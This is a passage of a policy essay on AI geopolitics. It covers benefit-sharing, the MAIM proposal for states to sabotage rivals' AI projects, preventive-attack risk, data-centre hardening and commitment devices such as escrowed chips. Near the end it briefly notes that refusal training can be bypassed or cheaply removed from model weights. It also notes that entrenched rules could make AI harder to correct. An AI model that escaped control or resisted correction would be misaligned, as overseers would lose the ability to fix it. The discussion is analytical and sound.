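The benefits that are safest for the leader usually give the laggard the least protection. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations old, or access that the provider can monitor and revoke. An older model that the laggard can run on its own computers fits Stafford and Trager's bargain much better than a revocable service does. The essay's most useful suggestion for a laggard is to halt its programme without fully dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. It acknowledges, but does not solve, the problem that ordinary ways of making promises credible might fail as the leader approached a decisive strategic advantage.

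Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation regime based on advanced chips and the existing controls on exporting them. Chips are easier to count than ideas, but a laggard that depended on foreign suppliers would lose its ability to race as its chips aged. To keep its leverage, it would need a reserve of chips or the means to make them.

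Smaller states may have other things to bargain with. According to an analysis published by the Stanford research programme REAP, some countries have leverage because AI companies need them as customers, and others could refine valuable local data. But that leverage may be a "depreciating asset", since a country might be able to use it only once before companies turned elsewhere. Many of these countries worry mainly about dependence and geopolitical subordination, which a larger payment would not remove.

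Rivalry between the great powers also gives smaller states a choice of suppliers. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as part of a plan that included technology sharing. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, interprets this as an attempt to set up an institution parallel to Western ones (NIPP, 2026). Even if that is true, a country with two offers can refuse one. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* argues that competition is likely to bring developing states more technology, and that a stable agreement between Washington and Beijing could weaken the incentive to provide it. A settlement that made the two strongest powers safer could therefore leave other states with less leverage, unless they were parties to it.

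### The danger of keeping a rival able to race

Sharing technology prevents a race by keeping the rival close enough that it could still race. The objection is that this leaves the danger in place. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and highly hostile laggard may gamble for an advantage by cutting corners on safety, so keeping such a rival close could be worse than letting it fall behind.

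Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the danger grows during a pause. He considers a follower six months behind a leader and assumes that computing power keeps growing while research stops. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it would need only 5.74, although the gap in capability had not changed. The less time a country has to answer secret progress, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9. His numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of either country, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact dates. Plan A of the AI Futures Project, which he discusses, would need the United States and China to pause for five years.

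This conflicts with the case for a small gap. A small gap makes a follower's threat credible, but it also makes the follower's cheating harder to respond to. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

A defender of the bargain can reply that the alternative is rarely a rival that is both behind and harmless. A state that must destroy its programme first has good reason to refuse, and it then stays in the race without inspectors. If it fears subordination, it may prefer to attack. The useful comparison is between a rival with an idle programme under inspection and the same rival working at full speed in secret.

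The parties can also choose which capabilities the laggard keeps. If it keeps engineers and chips that would take many months to put back to work, it has a fallback and the leader has time to respond. Iran's enriched uranium was also a fallback, but its enemies took it for preparation, and inspectors eventually could no longer locate it. Sharing safety research carries less risk than sharing the methods for building stronger models. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both sides extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

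The reply is convincing while the milestone is distant, but less so when it is near. In the earlier example, with a one-in-ten chance of reaching the milestone each year and no earnings from research, the bargain holds if the laggard's chance of winning a race is between 15 and 55 per cent. Below that range the laggard has no threat, and above it the laggard prefers to race. If the yearly chance of reaching the milestone rises to one in two, the remaining shared technology is worth only 8 to the laggard, and the range shrinks to between 15 and 23 per cent. The leader could widen the range by offering more technology each year, but that would help the laggard catch up and improve its chance of winning.

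## A proposal to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance

A bargain over shared technology weakens as the decisive milestone gets closer, and a laggard that trusts neither the bargain nor its own chances in a race may turn to force. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a strategy around that threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any state making an aggressive bid for sole AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side holds back because the other could still retaliate after an attack.

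They claim both that MAIM will happen by default and that governments should encourage it. These claims need separate support, because states might well sabotage one another in ways that nobody should welcome.

### How the threat would work

Rivals mainly fear artificial superintelligence, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors, which could turn a small lead into a very large one. The developers could also lose control of the AI, which would threaten every country, including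 the developers' allies.

Rivals could act on this fear because AI development is easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres holding billions of dollars' worth of hardware are hard to put underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. In theory, a leader that knows this would avoid the most threatening steps.

A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes when it thinks a rival's project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They call such attacks pre-emption, but most would be preventive.

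The proposal includes measures to make the threat more predictable. Governments would discuss which developments they would not tolerate, start with mild interference and escalate in steps. They would avoid shielding their data centres in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off a destabilising race for some years and lead to agreements with inspections. In their view, wary states will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, also says that the framework would maintain strategic advantage and restrict the ambitions of rivals. That aim fits poorly with a balance that leaves every side's projects open to attack.

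Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies heavily on the premise that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Russia, they argue, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. In the worked case, this premise makes kL, the lowest chance that the leader keeps its word, zero, so promising a larger share cannot raise the settlement's floor.

It is reasonable to doubt that a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would keep its promises to share the gains of AI, since no government has ever been in that position. But distrust alone does not justify sabotage. Ukraine doubted Russia's assurances in 1994 but accepted them because the alternatives looked worse.

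### Why a guaranteed share would beat war

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the fullest assessment of the case for MAIM (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, starts from Fearon's commitment problem. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would free it to break any earlier treaty. He concludes that its rivals might have a strong self-interested case for war.

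In his account, the rivals could live with another country's superintelligence if they had a guarantee about its use. If the leader could somehow guarantee that it would leave other countries alone and share the new abundance with them, he thinks they would find this very attractive compared with risking nuclear war. This is consistent with the earlier numbers, in which a guaranteed share was worth 80 to the laggard and even a strike certain to work was worth only 70.

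Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had the advantage. He sees one reason it might behave well anyway. Even a country that could achieve any aim against any rival might have to give up or risk a lot to achieve some of them. Subduing China could divert resources from rapid growth at home, forfeit trade or put American cities at risk from a few surviving nuclear weapons. This matches Powell's limit on credible promises, which is that a leader can credibly offer no more than it would lose by taking the share back.

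### Three premises and a 25 per cent chance

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises. For simplicity, he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, but the roles could be reversed. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's credence | His main ground for it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70 per cent | China's awareness of AI will grow as its effects become visible |
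| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 per cent | The strategic logic is strong, but starting such attacks is hard for a government |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | About 60 per cent | China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and Americans would strongly prefer to avoid a major war |

The first premise depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improved very suddenly, China might not notice in time, and if it improved slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a transition of months to years would give China time to respond. China would also have reason to fear an American system that escaped control. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He also thinks that even an early superintelligence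 would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would deter an attack on China.

For the second premise, Delaney argues that governments put sovereignty above almost everything else, and that the United States has sometimes sought to replace governments that challenged its core interests. But China may expect fierce retaliation for attacks on American soil, or hope to copy American advances quickly enough to stay close. It would also have no obvious moment to act, since the United States could expand its computing capacity gradually. Delaney replies that ambiguous limits can still deter, and that mild attacks could show the United States where China's limits are. He also notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rival states, whereas physical attacks on civilian AI projects would break sharply with current practice.

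The third premise is about how the United States would respond to attack. Delaney thinks a democratic government would probably prefer a negotiated slowdown to nuclear war, especially if China also limited its own programme. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead, he expects the United States would escalate. American leaders might also think the threats were a bluff, or refuse to look weak.

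Multiplying the three credences gives about 25 per cent. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten increases it to 39 per cent. The original figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States does not back down. Delaney does not say that this outcome would mean war, but it accounts for much of the danger.

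He separates the forecast from the question of whether MAIM is desirable, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether extra time would make superintelligence safe, and how one values a future that the United States dominates against one that it shares with China. Someone who thinks safety is almost impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of escalation to get one, while someone who thinks nuclear war could ruin humanity's long-term future would not.

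### What makes leaders more likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) draw on the history and theory of preventive war and judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. RAND later published the analysis as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

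Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes in full in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. One is the expected shift in power. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

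The second and third variables are the effectiveness and cost of the available forms of attack. Force is more tempting when the rival depends on a few vulnerable sites, and much less tempting when the rival can recover quickly or retaliate. The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash include the expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, which covers the fear of subordination.

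Leaders would therefore start a preventive war only if they expected a shift that left them "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction" and believed that force could prevent it without causing a general war that might destroy them anyway. The pressure for war falls sharply if either belief weakens. Delaney's second premise is consistent with this because it covers sabotage as well as war, and Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war.

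They also find that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This may be because a state with a monopoly already has better weapons and a definite advantage to lose, whereas a laggard has to act on a forecast. The result is troubling for benefit-sharing, because the state making the promise may be more likely to attack than the laggard. American analysts have already discussed preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. A laggard that kept its programme as a fallback could become a target, as Iran did, whatever share the leader had promised.

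Another RAND paper, which an Argentine university circulated as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, argues that uncertainty about AGI might put leaders under especially strong pressure to act. But it might also discourage them from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. This agrees with maxmin expected utility, under which doubt about the AI front-runner favours an attack and doubt about the attack favours waiting.

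Some specialists think leaders should expect a much smaller shift in power. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that first-mover advantages are easy to overstate. Armies adapt to one another in war, so even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories. Policymakers who accepted this would have little reason for secrecy, haste or preventive attack.

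Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection on the same subject by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In the earlier example from his 1995 model, the declining state attacked when war cost it as much as one period's stake. If war cost more than six times that stake, the state would do better to accept the first period's benefit and whatever follows, however large the shift in power. A likely nuclear war would cost far more than that, but a small chance of one might not, so a government might still consider limited sabotage.

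Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman trace the danger back to the decision to race. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Anyone who favours racing because the winner would dominate the world will find this conclusion hard to avoid, since a rival that shares this belief has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. A leader who doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance has less to fear from sabotage, but also less reason to race.

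### The RAND criticism and the reply

Within weeks of MAIM's publication, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised its proposals in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), an evaluation for RAND. Mazarr restated the main objections in his own essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

One objection to the credibility of the sabotage threat is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that laboratories are poorly protected and that states could choose from many kinds of disruption. Both points may be right, because degrading a single project is much easier than stopping a national industry. A threat of temporary disruption could therefore be believable but too weak to stop a determined leader.

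The critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its own programme loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to escape one. It might even finish before its rival strikes and then be strong enough to prevent the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not stop superintelligence to be useful. The threat would force a racing state to spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods. If it pressed on, it would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not spell out these steps, which would presumably be more dangerous than the failed sabotage.

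The disagreement over timing is harder to settle. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small advances, so no moment will clearly justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, similarly contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable trigger. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated limit and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it.

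Hendrycks and Khoja do name a limit, the start of an intelligence recursion. They add that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. But a recursion inside a laboratory may be harder to see than a destroyed power grid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Another critic, David Abecassis, warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also say inspections could support earlier limits with a wider margin of safety.

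Rehman and colleagues' most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to threatening to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and could easily mistake an ordinary advance for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that discussing limits and having a graduated set of mild responses would make the situation less volatile.

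The reply is convincing only if governments already think in these terms. Mazarr reports that American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of official opinion in China describe a gradual competition with no decisive defeat in sight. If that is accurate, a public doctrine of sabotage might lead both governments to expect attacks that neither was planning. If governments come to expect a decisive shift anyway, agreed limits could make a mistaken attack less likely.

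### The data centres that drones hit in 2026

The debate was largely hypothetical until 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage and disrupted power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, two of the company's three groups of data centres in its Emirates region went offline. The article, citing the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon.

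The attack supports part of the case for MAIM. A country with a far weaker air force used drones to disable buildings that its enemy's technology industry had spent heavily on, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. The attack also stopped banking, payment and food-delivery services. A state that hit a rival's commercial data centres to slow its AI could therefore harm many civilians unconnected to the project, which would make retaliation more likely.

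Iran's drone attack is much weaker evidence on whether sabotage can delay a rival's AI programme. The sites it hit ran ordinary online services, and there is no sign that the damage slowed any American laboratory. The American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it. The attack did not end the American campaign either. Iran was already under heavy attack when it launched the drones, so it had little reason to fear provoking a war. China would have to consider that risk before hitting a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

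### Cyberattack, missile strikes and wider war

Delaney's list of possible actions escalates from cyberattacks and covert sabotage through assassinations and conventional missile strikes to the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks China is far less likely to take the later steps. Three cases are enough to compare the worst outcomes: a cyberattack on AI projects, conventional strikes on data centres in the leader's territory, and a wider war to stop its programme.

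All three can fail in similar ways. A leader may restore its systems from copies or move the work elsewhere, since destroying a building does not erase what researchers know. It may also disperse its computers, put them underground or cut off outside access, as Iran did with its uranium after the strikes of June 2025. The programme would then be harder for the laggard to attack and observe. Delaney points out that computing power is currently very centralised and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. The delay may therefore last longer than the repairs, but a laggard can't be sure that it will.

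An example shows how much the risk of escalation matters. On the scale used earlier, subordination is worth 5 to the laggard and the promised share is worth 80. Suppose nuclear war is 1,000 points worse than subordination. A failed attack that does not escalate leaves the laggard subordinated, and a successful one brings the gains in the table. The numbers are illustrative and chosen to be fairly generous to the attacker.

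| Form of attack | Lowest chance of a useful delay | Gain over subordination if it works | Highest chance of nuclear war | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20 per cent | 20 | 0.1 per cent | 8 |
| Strikes on data centres | 10 per cent | 40 | 5 per cent | −41 |
| Wider war | 20 per cent | 60 | 30 per cent | −283 |

Only the cyberattack has a floor above subordination. The laggard would do better to strike data centres than to accept subordination only if it were sure that the chance of nuclear war was below 0.4 per cent, and no planner could honestly give that assurance about missiles landing on the territory of a nuclear power. Even if nuclear war were only 100 points worse than subordination, strikes would have a floor of 4, just below the value of subordination. Strikes on the leader's data centres in a third country might escalate less, but they would leave its domestic sites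 running.

Even the cyberattack's advantage is fragile. Its floor would be 4 if planners could not rule out that it would achieve nothing, and they might not be able to, because nobody has published the results of trying to hold back a frontier AI programme this way. Under Wald's rule, the laggard would reject all three attacks unless it was certain that a cyberattack could never lead to nuclear war.

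Being better than subordination is also a low standard, because a laggard that accepts a settlement may still receive its share. The cyberattack's floor of 8 is higher than the settlement's only if the laggard can't be sure of even a 4 per cent chance that the leader will keep its promise. In the earlier case, the laggard struck mainly because a successful strike was worth almost as much as the promised share, but here a successful attack gains only time.

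The calculation changes if the leader's system might escape control, if that would be as bad as nuclear war, and if the laggard can't prevent it by settling. If a delay removed the danger completely, the cyberattack would beat the settlement once the laggard took seriously a chance of disaster above about 2 per cent. If the delay reduced the danger by only a tenth, the threshold would be about 18 per cent. Strikes on data centres would beat submitting only if the chance were above about 31 per cent, even if a successful strike removed the danger completely. The best argument for sabotage therefore depends more on the danger of losing control of AI than on distrust of the leader's promise. It also depends on how people would use the extra time, since the delay would only postpone the disaster if nobody used it to improve safety.

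If a cyberattack failed, a frightened laggard would also be under pressure to take the next step on Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder of gradually harsher responses, which relies on that possibility. A government deciding on the first step should therefore count the risks of the later ones it expects to take. If a failed cyberattack made missile strikes 2 per cent likely, and those strikes had a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the total chance of nuclear war would double from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and the cyberattack's floor would fall from 8 to about 7. If missile strikes became 20 per cent likely, the floor would be about −2, well below that of subordination.

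### Hardening the targets

Most of the critics propose making an attack less useful. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes getting through the transition safely by making the AI industry more resilient. Under Mazarr's proposed Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. Above all, they would protect their infrastructure and societies against AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

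Hendrycks and Khoja object that heavily hardening data centres could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and they expect an opaque, fortified race to bring panic. Delaney recommends that those who favour MAIM leave data centres open enough to attack and place them away from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and that those who would rather the United States race ahead protect them early.

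Protecting sites is risky while the work is under way. Suppose a leader's fortifications would lower the laggard's chance of a successful strike from 30 to 10 per cent in two years, which was enough to make the laggard settle in the worked case. The laggard then has a reason to strike before the fortifications are finished. The leader could reduce that pressure by fortifying its sites quietly before the laggard is seriously worried, or by offering inspections during construction.

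Resilience lowers the value of attacking but does not ease a laggard's fear of subordination. A state that can no longer threaten the leader's data centres may settle because it has no better option, and the leader then has less reason to offer generous terms. Mazarr partly addresses this by proposing promises of restraint, including demonstrated restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not fear subjugation. He acknowledges that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

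## Proposals for a leader to bind itself in advance

The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes would be more credible to a laggard if the leader could make them hard to break. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell of GovAI and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ask how the United States might do this before it builds AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work.

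One proposal is for the United States to promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage and could do so easily. The proposal's term for using the advantage this way is "trampling", the most extreme form of subordination. The promise doesn't cover payments, so a leader could keep it and still withhold a laggard's share of the gains. Sharing technology and threatening sabotage are both meant to stop one country from getting so far ahead, while this promise would apply if one did.

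Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. But a rival that believes it is possible may still attack. The rival may also not distinguish between the American government and the companies that build the AI. Chinese military researchers, for example, repeatedly treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

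### Two obstacles

The power shift problem is that a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a leader that AI has made far richer and stronger. If a leader deposited a sum equal to a tenth of its economy as a guarantee, and its economy then grew a thousandfold, the deposit would be worth one ten-thousandth of the economy.

The type shift problem is that a leader's intentions can change. Game theorists use "type" for a player's hidden characteristics, here how much the leader wants to dominate others. New officials may replace restrained ones, and the same officials may want more as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held this much power, so a record of moderation is weak evidence of how someone would use it.

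### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act meant to show sincerity because it costs the sender something. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on whether it keeps its promise? | Example |
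|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a military base to protect an ally |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Running that base every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit |

The paper's appendices test each signal in a small game, adapted from work by Fearon and Powell. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the laggard then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the laggard holds back, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the laggard.

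Suppose, for illustration, that each side loses 20 in a war and the laggard loses 100 if it is subordinated. Dominance is worth 60 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and peace with the promise kept counts as zero for everyone.

A restrained leader would pay a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the same war and also gain dominance. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so a laggard learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them however it behaves. Economic growth would also make the later payments easier to bear.

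Tying hands can work only if the penalty is large enough. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 30, an aggressive leader still gains 30 by breaking it. If the penalty is 60 or more, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking it. Both kinds of leader would then make the pledge, so the laggard still could not tell which it faced, but it would be safe with either. A reducible cost works under the same condition, and a deposit of 60 would be enough.

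In one special case, the pledge does separate the two kinds of leader. An aggressive leader might fear that if it left its advantage unused, a rival would catch up. If it expected to lose 20 or more as a result, and the penalty were at least 80, it would rather fight now than sign. Its refusal would reveal its intentions but also lead to war.

### Why reputation is a weak penalty

The usual penalty for breaking a public pledge is a loss of reputation, but Patell and Guest think that penalty would be too small here. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States gains from it. Other governments normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. They concede that reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant.

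A survey experiment by Makito Takei found that the prospect of a damaged reputation can make assurances credible. But the study concerned ordinary international politics in East Asia, where other states can still retaliate.

The last appendix considers a restrained leader that may later turn aggressive and break its promise. The laggard holds back only if the probability p of this is no higher than c/V, where c is the laggard's loss from war and V its loss from subordination. In the example this limit is 20 per cent. If the laggard's loss from war were 50, the limit would rise to 50 per cent, so a laggard that expects to lose much more from war can tolerate much more doubt about the leader.

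This result assumes that a leader that turns aggressive will break its promise, but in the earlier game a penalty of 60 stops an aggressive leader too. A change of intentions matters only if the leader comes to value dominance at more than the penalty, a qualification the appendix leaves out. Designers of a commitment should therefore set the penalty well above what today's leaders would gain by breaking it.

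### Deposits and chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets for the parties to an agreement. The United States would hand over money, other assets or computing power, and would lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow.

One problem with leaving assets with a custodian is deciding when to return them. If the custodian returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the leader can go on using, so that the custodian never has to return it. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and operate them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the custodian could return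 the assets a set number of years after the United States reached an agreed milestone in AI, which would give the laggard time to catch up or negotiate.

The second difficulty is setting the size of the deposit, because politicians would resist a large one and economic growth would make a small one meaningless. The deposit could rise with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

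The third is theft, because a leader strong enough to overpower its rivals could also take back its deposit by force. The custodian might destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, which would mean the leader had to strike two targets at once.

Chips held abroad are better collateral than money, because computing power would probably become more valuable to the leader as AI became more powerful. But chips age, so the leader would have to keep replacing them, and losing them would matter little if it kept most of its computing power at home. The host would need the courage to act against the strongest country in the world. Destroying the chips would punish the leader without helping the laggard, unless the agreement also gave the laggard something of value. That would raise e, what the laggard has left after a broken promise.

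American companies already run data centres abroad, but escrow requires the United States to have less control over chips in other countries, and current policy aims for more. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in third countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

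### Weapons that restrain their owner

Other proposals, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make trampling physically difficult. One example is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A laggard would have to be sure that the limits were real and that the leader was not secretly building ordinary weapons to replace the shields. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal.

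The hardest requirement is that neither side can fool the shield. Its owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each government would have reason to press for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Patell and Guest therefore suggest simpler limits, such as making a missile disable itself if it enters a rival's airspace, because working out a location is easier than judging who started a war. But that missile could not be used to retaliate, so the leader would give up part of its nuclear deterrent.

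The closest existing device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shows that governments can lock their weapons reliably, but it is meant to stop rogue officers, and the government keeps the codes.

Under automatic degradation, a first strike by the leader would trigger damage to the leader's own assets. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous, so the United States would want a way to cancel the shutdown, but a dominant leader could abuse that override.

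Patell and Guest mention the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a legal precedent. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, though this penalty applied only to Iran.

Patell and Guest add that a manual kill switch may already exist. American agencies reported in 2024 that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained lasting access to critical American infrastructure. A penalty that the laggard can impose itself needs no inspectors, but it is also a means of sabotage, so the leader has a strong reason to remove it.

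### AI systems that refuse

Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest compare their idea to Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi's proposal for treaty-following AI. An AI that followed the UN Charter would have a similar duty to respect sovereignty.

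The modest version of the rule would be a public signal. Officials who wanted the AI to help subdue another country would first have to remove the rule, and requiring them to do so publicly would make it more embarrassing. In the ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help, whoever gave the order. This would be a real guarantee, but it faces several problems.

Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the training. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo that training. An AI that refused to plan an attack might still invent a material or technique that made one possible, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would also stop much useful research.

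The last problem is that a system that respects sovereignty might help build a successor that doesn't. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same rule. They warn that this could make AI harder to correct after a mistake, and that someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build devices into AI chips to enforce agreed limits, for example by preventing a system from acquiring certain capabilities. Its designers think the technology may take "several years" to develop. It would not solve the problem of inventions, because a system without any obviously dangerous skill could still speed up weapons research.

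### What a laggard could check

To trust any of these guarantees, a laggard would need to know that the leader's known systems are unable or unwilling to trample it, and that the leader is hiding no other capable systems. Patell and Guest say the technology for checking known systems is at a relatively early stage. The leader would also want to keep its methods secret from the inspectors' governments. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors might have to track most of the large stocks of computing power in the United States.

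A laggard that follows maxmin expected utility judges each measure by how it would perform if the leader were aggressive and already dominant. Suppose that in the earlier game the laggard puts the chance that the leader is restrained between 60 and 90 per cent, with a best estimate of 75 per cent. It holds back only if that chance is at least 80 per cent, so at first it would attack whether it used its best estimate or its lowest.

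The leader then makes a conciliatory gesture that a restrained government seems twice as likely to make as an aggressive one. The best estimate of the probability that the leader is restrained rises to about 86 per cent, so a laggard that relies on it now holds back. A cautious laggard that can't rule out an aggressive leader imitating a restrained one perfectly keeps its lowest estimate at 60 per cent. Even if it were sure that the gesture was twice as likely from a restrained leader, that estimate would rise only to 75 per cent, which is still too low for it to hold back.

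| Measure | What the laggard would have to check | What exists now | Could it raise the lowest chance that the promise is kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
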